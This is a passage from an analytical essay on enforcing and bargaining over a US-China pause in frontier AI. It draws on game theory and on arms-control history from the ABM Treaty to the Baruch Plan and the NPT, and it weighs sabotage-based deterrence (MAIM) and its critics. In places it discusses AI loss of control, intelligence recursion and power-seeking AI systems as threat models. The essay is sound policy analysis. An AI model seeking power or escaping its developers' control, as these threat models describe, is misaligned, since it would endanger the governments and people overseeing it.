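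More closely matched rivals have less time to answer a breach. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and restraint could not hold even at the start unless monitoring were cheaper. Asia Society estimates that the best American and Chinese models are only two to three months apart, so Gan's main example may be too optimistic.

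In another respect it may be too pessimistic. In the game, a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the frozen leader. But in Gan's simulation, even a leader that stays frozen for the full 36 months restarts with more compute and still finishes first. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to launch a disabling attack.

Greater danger can also make the threat to restart less believable. When Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those of his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join in, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and restraint can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4 at the original monitoring cost. In earlier models, shared danger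 helps an agreement by pushing T below C. Danger too small to do that may still be enough to make the leader unwilling to race in response to a breach.

### Three ways to respond

Gan considers only one response, which is to resume the race. The injured country could also impose economic penalties or sabotage the secret project. If X is what a caught cheat ends up with, the chance of a timely and successful response must be at least (T − C)/(T − X). With Gan's payoffs, this gives:

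| Response | What the cheat gets (X) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Resume the race | 1.0 | 32% |
| Resume the race and impose penalties that cost the cheat 1 | 0.0 | 22% |
| Impose the same penalties but keep pausing | 2.2 | 70% |
| Destroy the secret project, wasting the 0.6 spent on it | 1.9 | 54% |
| Destroy it at no other cost to the cheat | 2.5 | 100% |

Resuming the race does the most damage of the single responses in the table, because the cheat loses its head start and both sides face the danger again. The injured country can also do it without anyone's permission. But to be able to do so, it has to keep its engineers, chips and plans ready throughout the pause, which makes a rival wonder whether it is planning its own breakout.

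Economic penalties are less dangerous but weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and take severe sanctions as a baseline. They add that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations.

Sanctions between great powers have a discouraging record. In January 1980, President Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by stopping the sale of 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviet Union. The Soviets bought most of what they needed elsewhere, American farmers objected, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. Sanctions also usually take months or years to hurt, and a country that expects to have superintelligence by then may not care.

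The most relevant penalty the United States could threaten is cutting off China's supply of advanced chips, but it already restricts that supply, so the threat has no force. Washington could make the controls a usable penalty by promising to lift them under an agreement and restore them after a breach, but China could stockpile a large number of chips while they were lifted.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

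Sabotage has received the most attention. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival powers will sabotage any project that threatens to give one of them control over the rest. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They don't think it requires a treaty, and they dismiss voluntary pauses as toothless without a threat of force. Their argument has five premises:

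1. If one country alone builds superintelligence, it will either dominate its rivals or lose control of the AI, and both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals will see such a project coming.
3. They are able to disable it.
4. They would rather attack it than wait.
5. A country that expects such an attack will not start.

**Would one country dominate?** In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the leader will get far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate them, given the gradual progress, stolen models and surviving nuclear forces already discussed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow very quickly in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research their successors without human help. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both sides are forecasting. But the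 premise holds as long as governments fear domination, because they may then act whether or not the forecast is right.

**Rivals may not notice a breach in time.** The proposed red line is a recursion in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes far too late, because a recursion could produce a decisive weapon before anyone outside noticed. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy knows less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

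Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years. They also say that red lines need not be exact. American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. If two governments misjudge each other, a small act of sabotage can show where the line is.

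Vagueness probably deters gross violations, but it seems less suited to a contest in which each step looks like ordinary commercial progress. MIRI also points out that the proposal is circular, because rivals are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to threaten.

**Would sabotage work?** Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks: spying, hidden sabotage (such as corrupting a training run), open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes and finally wider hostilities. A developer could put its data centres underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost a total of several hundred billion dollars.

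MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that David Abecassis describes in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing.

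Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful, and that a country that must guard against sabotage has less to spend on research. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is a retreat from the claim that rivals can reliably prevent a project from succeeding.

An attack could also make the rival more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly push a programme into smaller hidden sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to detect.

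**Would rivals attack?** A cyberattack on an American AI project could be very dangerous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. Governments also regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defence.

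Patell and Guest agree that a country might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its existence. But if so, the other side might also accept that risk to protect its project, so threats of war would not necessarily keep the peace, even if both sides were willing to carry them out.

**Would the other side back down?** Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well keep going. This is the case in the last row of the table above, where even near-certain sabotage fails to deter.

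The objection is strong against sabotage that only stops the project. It is weaker once we count the investment that the sabotage wastes, and weaker still if the attacker also threatens something else. But MIRI warns that threatening power grids or other targets unrelated to AI makes escalation much more likely.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later put numbers on a shorter version of the argument. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show how several plausible premises can lead to an unlikely conclusion.

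### Sabotage inside an agreement

The critics mostly object to sabotage as a substitute for an agreement. Sabotage has some advantages as a way to enforce one, because the agreement would define what is forbidden and inspectors could supply the evidence. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or at data centres large enough for frontier training. Rivals can see these facilities, and an earlier line leaves more time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also regard deterrence as a temporary step towards agreements with inspections.

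Even then, sabotage would get harder with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. If projects also become resistant to hacking, missiles will be the only remaining means of sabotage. They add that rivals who expect to fight each other with AI may train systems to seek power, which would increase the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce.

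In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep data centres vulnerable, put them far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on data centres that the other side could destroy. But the same weaknesses that let a rival's spies in may help criminals and terrorists steal a dangerous model, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for strong security against such theft. Governments would have to find a way to leave a project open to a rival's spies while keeping criminals and terrorists out.

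*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes making AI systems and the industries around them more resilient. Mazarr's proposal, described earlier, has a similar aim. A government's choice between resilience and vulnerability depends on which kind of breach it fears most. Resilience helps if it expects to be the victim of a stronger rival, while vulnerability helps if it wants to stop the rival from becoming stronger.

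### The ABM Treaty of 1972

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a treaty in which two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Each country could defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors per area, and in 1974 they reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States built a site in North Dakota and shut it in 1976, within months of completing it.

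A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might think it could attack first and survive the retaliation. Each side protected the other's ability to retaliate by giving up national missile defences. This also removed one reason to build more missiles, since neither side had to overcome expanding defences.

But the treaty protected retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on the ability to attack first. A country with nuclear-armed submarines can wait because they would survive a first strike, but a country that plans to sabotage a secret AI project can't wait long, because the project could be beyond its reach once it succeeds. Vulnerable data centres would therefore give both sides a way to punish cheating, but also a reason to strike early on uncertain evidence.

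The treaty's rules on radars are a better model for AI because they in effect limited the slowest part of a breakout. A nationwide defence would need huge radars to guide its interceptors. The radars took years to build, while a factory might turn out interceptors much faster. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding a defence. If one side began building large radars inland, the other would have years to respond.

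### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation.

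The United States stayed in the treaty and complained publicly and in the commission the two countries had set up for such disputes. Some officials wanted to leave, partly because Reagan had just begun his own missile defence research programme. The Soviets also complained, about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the U.S. Congress visit the radar, which they found unfinished. The Soviets stopped construction the next month. In 1988 the United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze promised in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions, and in October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it had violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Dismantling began the following year, and the two countries signed the new treaty, START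 I, in July 1991.

According to later Russian accounts, planners chose the inland site mainly because building on frozen ground further north would have cost much more. The radar was probably meant to warn of missiles launched from submarines. If so, the Soviet Union broke the rule to save money and was not preparing a national defence. If the American government had treated the radar as the start of such a defence, it would have abandoned the treaty over a misunderstanding, though the violation was real.

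The United States could tolerate six years of argument because the radar was unfinished and would have been of little use without many more interceptors. Refusing to sign START also withheld something the Soviet leaders wanted, and the United States could lift that penalty as soon as they complied. Even so, the penalty might not have worked without Gorbachev, who came to power two years after the radar's discovery and wanted better relations anyway.

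### How the treaty ended

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He wanted defences against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea, but the treaty forbade either side to defend its whole territory. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. The treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

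President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never come into force. No immediate arms race followed, but in March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including an underwater drone, as a response to the American withdrawal.

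The treaty survived a serious violation because both sides still wanted its benefits. It ended when the United States no longer wanted them, even though there was no violation to punish. A Russian threat to resume the arms race would not have saved the treaty, because the United States no longer feared a Russian build-up very much.

Negotiators could at least slow a country's exit by requiring it to give notice and keep admitting inspectors until the notice expires. This would give the other side time to prepare. The notice period would need to be longer than the time the other side takes to restart, and a government planning a breakout might ignore the requirement.

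### After a false alarm

Inspectors will sometimes report a breach that has not happened. Gan assumes in his game that every finding is true, but notes that false findings could make agreement harder. As a rough illustration, suppose a country cheats in 2% of years, and monitoring catches 32% of real breaches but gives a false alarm in 5% of the years without cheating. Then only about 12% of alarms are real, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years of honest compliance is 40%.

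Any of those alarms could restart the race under a grim trigger, in which one breach ends cooperation permanently. A second check, in which inspectors visit the suspected site, makes this much less likely to happen by mistake. If inspectors confirm 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 12% before the visit to about 70% once they confirm it.

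But visits take time. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that North Korea seemed to be building a secret nuclear plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, despite having agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear programme. American inspectors got in the following May and found empty tunnels. The 1994 agreement survived, but clearing up the alarm had taken nine months, longer than the 8.6-month window after a year of pausing in Gan's example. If the injured country waits for the result before acting, even a one-month check would bring the deadline for the whole agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

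An injured country could save time by preparing to restart while the inspectors work. It would need to tell its rival exactly what it was doing, or the preparations might cause alarm. An emergency channel of the kind Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026 would help.

North Korea also provides an example of an agreement that did not recover. In October 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the next month the United States and its partners stopped the fuel deliveries they had promised under the 1994 agreement. By January North Korea had expelled inspectors and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. The accusation was broadly right, but the response released North Korea from the limits it was still keeping on plutonium and gave it no easy way to return to the agreement.

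Game theory offers a less drastic punishment than a permanent race. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that members of a cartel who can't tell cheating from bad luck can still cooperate if they punish suspected cheating for a limited time and then start again. In the earlier repeated game, where T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, a government gains 2 by cheating. If it gives each round nine tenths of the weight of the one before, it loses 1.8 from one round of racing, which is too little to deter cheating, but 3.4 from two. Both sides can return to restraint after the second round.

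A limited race in AI would be harder to undo than a price war, because neither side could unlearn what it learned. The injured country might instead take a step only as large as the cheat's, with inspectors watching, and then both would stop again. This would restore the balance and let both sides return to the agreement. It would also leave them with more dangerous AI than they had before the breach, so an agreement could survive only a few such repairs.

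## Dividing power and gains between rivals

Two governments may both prefer a freeze to a race, and trust each other to comply, yet keep racing for years because they disagree on the terms of the freeze. Inspections and threats of retaliation protect an agreement once the rivals have reached one, but do not help them choose its terms.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states involves both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem. There are many ways to write an arms treaty, and the states will rank them differently, so they have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them. Earlier theorists had concentrated on enforcement and concluded that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon found that this expectation also makes them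 bargain harder.

### Two kinds of freeze

Suppose one country leads another in a dangerous technology, and the two could agree to either of two freezes. The first stops both countries where they are, which locks in the lead. The second lets the follower catch up before it has to stop. The table gives each side's gain per year compared with a race.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze that locks in the lead | 6 | 4 |
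| Freeze that lets the follower catch up | 4 | 6 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Both countries would be better off with either freeze than with none. But each gains an extra 2 a year from the freeze it prefers, so each may hold out in the hope that the other will give in. Each year a country holds out, it loses the 4 it would have gained by accepting the other freeze.

Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In Fearon's model, if neither side gives in immediately, the average wait for an agreement is

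*D* = *s*/[*r*(*w*₁ + *w*₂)].

Here *s* is the extra yearly gain a side would get from its preferred terms (2 in the example), *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the yearly gains the two sides would get from the terms they like less (4 each), and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future.

| Discount rate | Present value of getting one's own way | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1.25 years |
| 10% | 20 | 2.5 years |
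| 5% | 40 | 5 years |
| 2% | 100 | 12.5 years |

A low discount rate makes the prize larger, while the loss from another year of waiting stays at 4. Impatient governments have a high discount rate, and so do governments that expect an election or some other change to make the agreement irrelevant soon. Fearon points out that central banks usually agree quickly on a short joint effort to steady a currency, while Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands.

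The same concern for the future that discouraged cheating in the repeated game also gives a government more reason to hold out for better terms. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrain an existential technology for decades.

Shared danger also shortens the bargaining. If both governments thought the race so dangerous that even the worse freeze was worth 20 a year to them, the average wait at a 10% discount rate would fall from two and a half years to six months.

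A side that wins very favourable terms may also find them hard to enforce. In the repeated game, where equal terms gave each side 3, cooperation required both sides to give the next round at least half the weight of the present one. If unequal terms give one side 4 and the other 2, the disadvantaged side must give the next round at least three quarters of the weight of the present one. Fearon adds that a weaker state will accept more unequal terms, because it would do worse without an agreement.

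The model allows only two possible agreements, whereas real governments can usually settle on terms in between. In models with many possible compromises, governments generally agree quickly if each knows exactly what the other would accept. Without that knowledge, agreement can still be delayed, because a government may have to hold out to prove that it needs better terms. Fearon therefore predicts long standoffs only in some cases.

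His model also assumes that the payoffs stay the same while the two sides wait. In an arms race the balance of power keeps changing, and each side may expect it to change in its own favour. In June 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

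Fearon sees Dulles's memo as evidence of a war of attrition. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, concluded that most American officials of the time preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached. Better terms can end a war of attrition, but they can't help if one side doesn't want an agreement at all. Historians must choose between the same two explanations for why the first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed.

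### The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal

At the end of 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because they had a veto there.

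Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to work out what the United States should propose. Five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, wrote the plan, and Robert Oppenheimer had the most influence on it. They finished in March 1946.

The consultants did not think inspections would be enough if each country ran its own atomic industry. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run nuclear power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants believed nobody could turn into a weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that they were wrong about the fuel.

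The plan also provided for the arrangement's possible collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if governments seized the ones on their own territory. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and factories in stages, and would not stop its own atomic work before the Authority existed.

### What Baruch changed

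President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants. The plan he presented on 14 June 1946 differed from theirs in three main ways:

- **Punishment.** The consultants had left this out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent it.
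- **Ownership.** Private companies would keep most of the mining and refining, with the Authority licensing or inspecting them.
- **The first step.** The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that point.

Under Baruch's terms, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after a system of control was working and punishments were in place. Evatt quoted these terms in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message to the Australian prime minister and a colleague.

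Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have learned Soviet secrets in the first stage and then walked away. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue.

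The order was worse for the Soviet Union because its concessions were harder to take back. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States could have resumed making bombs, but the Americans would still have known where the Soviet uranium was.

### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
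|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey resources and set up controls | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Governments consider how to check compliance |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| Who takes the first risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |

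The two delegations argued mostly about the veto, which probably mattered much less than the order of disarmament. If the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, the only serious punishment would have been war, and the other powers could have gone to war whatever the Security Council decided. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that some delegates privately called Baruch's clause against the veto "unrealistic". But he had told the American public that the clause was essential, so it was hard for him to compromise. Papers Past's *United States' Stand* records that in October he declared the United States would refuse any agreement that included a veto.

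The Soviet position moved slightly that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, reports that in November he approved an offer of permanent international control with special inspection bodies, as long as they operated within the Security Council system. One of his scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection, so the offer may have been meant mainly for the public.

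On 30 December the commission approved its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, it had effectively failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Would Stalin have accepted better terms?

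Wallace's criticism suggests that a fairer order of steps might have worked. In December 1945, the State Department had prepared a more flexible plan that allowed the parties to start a later stage before completing the earlier one. Zaidi and Dafoe also find much avoidable confusion on the American side. Baruch's pride shaped the proposal, and he brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy to advise him.

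Even so, they call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. They draw on histories by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok and others, which describe Stalin as fully committed to his own bomb from August 1945 and not wanting foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given the bomb up. In October 1946 another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control.

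The Americans were not ready for an equal bargain either. According to the Department of Energy's history, they never considered concessions on the overall plan, whatever they thought about the veto. Many officials believed that their monopoly would last for years and would give them power over the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart.

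It seems more likely that Stalin would have refused, but nobody tested this. The United States never offered to give up its bombs early, Gromyko gave his verdict long afterwards, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Offering better terms would have shown more clearly whether Stalin wanted an agreement, but it would have exposed the United States to more risk if he did not.

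Both governments also thought they would lose little by waiting, because American officials expected to keep their lead and Stalin expected to catch up. Any agreement had to offer Stalin more than he could get by building a bomb himself. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the rivals might have found a bargain more easily if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional power, or if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.

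### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

A generation earlier, rivals of unequal strength had agreed on terms in less than three months. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped.

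The treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, set a limit on each navy's total tonnage of these ships:

| Country | Tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage. Its naval planners thought a fleet of that size could defeat an American fleet that had just crossed the Pacific, but that a fleet at 60% could not. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% anyway. The navy was already taking almost a third of the government's budget, and he knew that the United States could build far more ships than Japan if the race continued.

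In return, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or enlarge its naval bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain made the same promise about Hong Kong. An American fleet would therefore have had no strong base near Japan, which partly made up for the missing 10%. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to, so Hughes could hold firm without much risk of losing the treaty. Fearon lists uncertainty about the other side's minimum as one of the main reasons negotiations are delayed, and the Americans did not have that uncertainty.

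Competition moved to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, so the navies built many of almost exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 limited each navy's cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines.

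Many Japanese officers considered the lower ratio a humiliation, and the government had accepted the London terms over the naval staff's objections. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931. Later governments gave the armed forces much more say and wanted a navy equal to the American one. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

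The ratio had lasted almost 15 years. It suited Japan while its government wanted to save money and get along with the other powers, but not once the government was planning to dominate East Asia. The terms were also easier to settle than those of 1946. All three navies had battleships and would keep some, whereas Baruch and Gromyko were arguing about who would be defenceless first. Hughes had also begun with a large and visible American sacrifice.

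### Whom an AI freeze would favour

Beijing suspects that a freeze would be a trap, and Washington fears that it would let China catch up. Both concerns could be justified, because "freeze" covers quite different agreements.

| What the agreement limits | Effect on the gap | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's best model, at its present level | The American lead remains, except for what China learns from abroad | Beijing |
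| Both countries' models, at the American level | China catches up | Washington |
| Computing power, at a fixed ratio | The United States keeps an advantage of limited size | Both, over the number |
| The training of more powerful models, but not the use of existing ones | Competition moves to factories, robots and services | Whichever country expects to do worse there |

Friedman's essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises the concessions to China in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. He argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the most likely to put Washington off, and that Beijing would see an agreement preserving a decisive American advantage as containment. He adds that verification can't create a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

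That is true, but an acceptable division may still exist. If the best Chinese models are two or three months behind, the first two freezes in the table differ by only a few months of progress. The gap in computing power may be harder to settle, because a freeze that kept the American chip controls would preserve an advantage China hopes to overcome.

American fears also go beyond losing an advantage. Fearon distinguishes a quarrel over terms from what he calls a relative-gains problem, in which a state fears that its rival will use what it gains from an agreement to extort more later. A threat to retaliate would do little to prevent this, because the shift in power may leave the injured state too weak to carry it out. The fear would block an agreement only if the two sides could find no way to divide the gains that kept their relative power roughly steady.

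A fixed ratio is the most direct way to divide power between rivals. It keeps the leader ahead but limits how far the follower can fall behind. However, a ratio of computing power is hard to translate into a ratio of capability. If the computing power needed to match a given model halves every year, a country with three fifths of its rival's computing power would reach each new level of capability about nine months later, other things being equal. A ratio of 5 to 3, which Japan accepted for battleships, could therefore leave China further behind than it is now.

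Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, but nobody has found a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The weaker side in a nuclear agreement may therefore be able to accept fewer weapons, whereas a modest difference in AI capability could be decisive.

A short-term agreement, renegotiated when it expires, would lower the stakes, so by Fearon's reasoning each side would have less to gain by holding out over the first ratio. But each renewal gives a country that has grown stronger or changed its aims a chance to leave.

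**Phased steps** let the rivals begin before they settle the final balance. Friedman favours narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. The history of the Baruch Plan also suggests that neither side should have to make its irreversible concessions first. If China revealed all its data centres in exchange for a promise of chips later, it would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946.

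Chips are hard to take back after delivery. Renting out computing power in American data centres would be a more reversible concession, because the owner could cut off access after a breach of the agreement. Washington restricted such access in November but could offer to lift those restrictions.

With a **side payment**, the side that gets its preferred terms compensates the other. In the first example, the leader gained 6 a year from locking in its lead and the follower gained 4. If the leader handed over benefits worth 1 a year, both would gain 5. Japan's compensation in 1922 was the promise about Pacific bases, and China's might be fewer export controls. The two governments would still have to bargain over the size of the payment, but they could adjust it in small amounts, which is harder when the choice is between keeping a lead and losing it. The follower would also need some assurance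 that the payments would continue after it stopped its own programme.

**Shared access** to the benefits gives both countries a reason to stay in the agreement. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted every country to have nuclear power, and later agreements offered civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The United States and China could similarly share medical discoveries made with AI, or give each other's scientists access to certain models. Aschenbrenner's offer to share benefits would come only after an American victory, when China could no longer do much about a broken promise.

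Sharing results is safer than sharing the models that produced them, because a model that can design a medicine may also help design a weapon. Assuming that a shared model would be harmless would repeat the mistake the consultants made about denatured fuel. But results alone may not satisfy a government that wants to produce them itself. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might prefer less capable AI under their own control to better AI from an international project that limited their military and exposed their research.

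Even with these remedies, the size of the lead would still affect how hard it is to reach a bargain. If the two countries are almost level, they have less to divide and should find it easier to agree on terms. But they would also have less time to respond if one side broke the agreement, as in Gan's model. A longer American lead would ease that problem but give China more reason to reject a freeze that preserved the lead.

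## Bringing in other states and private actors

An agreement between the United States and China would not stop anyone else. If both halted, a third country could carry on, hire the engineers they no longer needed and eventually overtake them. Suppose ten other countries could build the technology, and each has an independent 5% chance of starting in any year. The chance that none of them starts is 60% over one year and 8% over five. A leading country that expects this has less reason to stop.

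Two rivals who cooperate can put pressure on other countries that neither could apply alone. While the rivals compete, a country that one of them refuses to supply or protect can turn to the other. Cooperation removes that option. The United States and the Soviet Union used this leverage to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

### How the superpowers wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman (2015) trace US-Soviet cooperation, which they call "collusion", to trouble inside each superpower's alliance. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China broke with Moscow and tested one in 1964. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, commenting in a review by the security studies forum ISSF, gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb.

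West Germany was the main obstacle to a treaty. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign anything that gave West Germany a share in controlling such weapons. The United States let the plan drop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) reports that by the end of 1966 the two governments had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. In August 1967 they presented identical draft treaties to a disarmament conference in Geneva.

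Other countries objected that the draft would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. Some of them were hard to ignore, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. Washington and Moscow therefore added to the draft, and the final treaty of 1968 contained a bargain:

- The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. They promised not to help anyone else get them, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.
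- All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA check that they were not diverting civilian nuclear material.
- Every member would help the others to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The nuclear powers did not have to accept inspections themselves. West Germany and Japan worried that this exemption would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA too.

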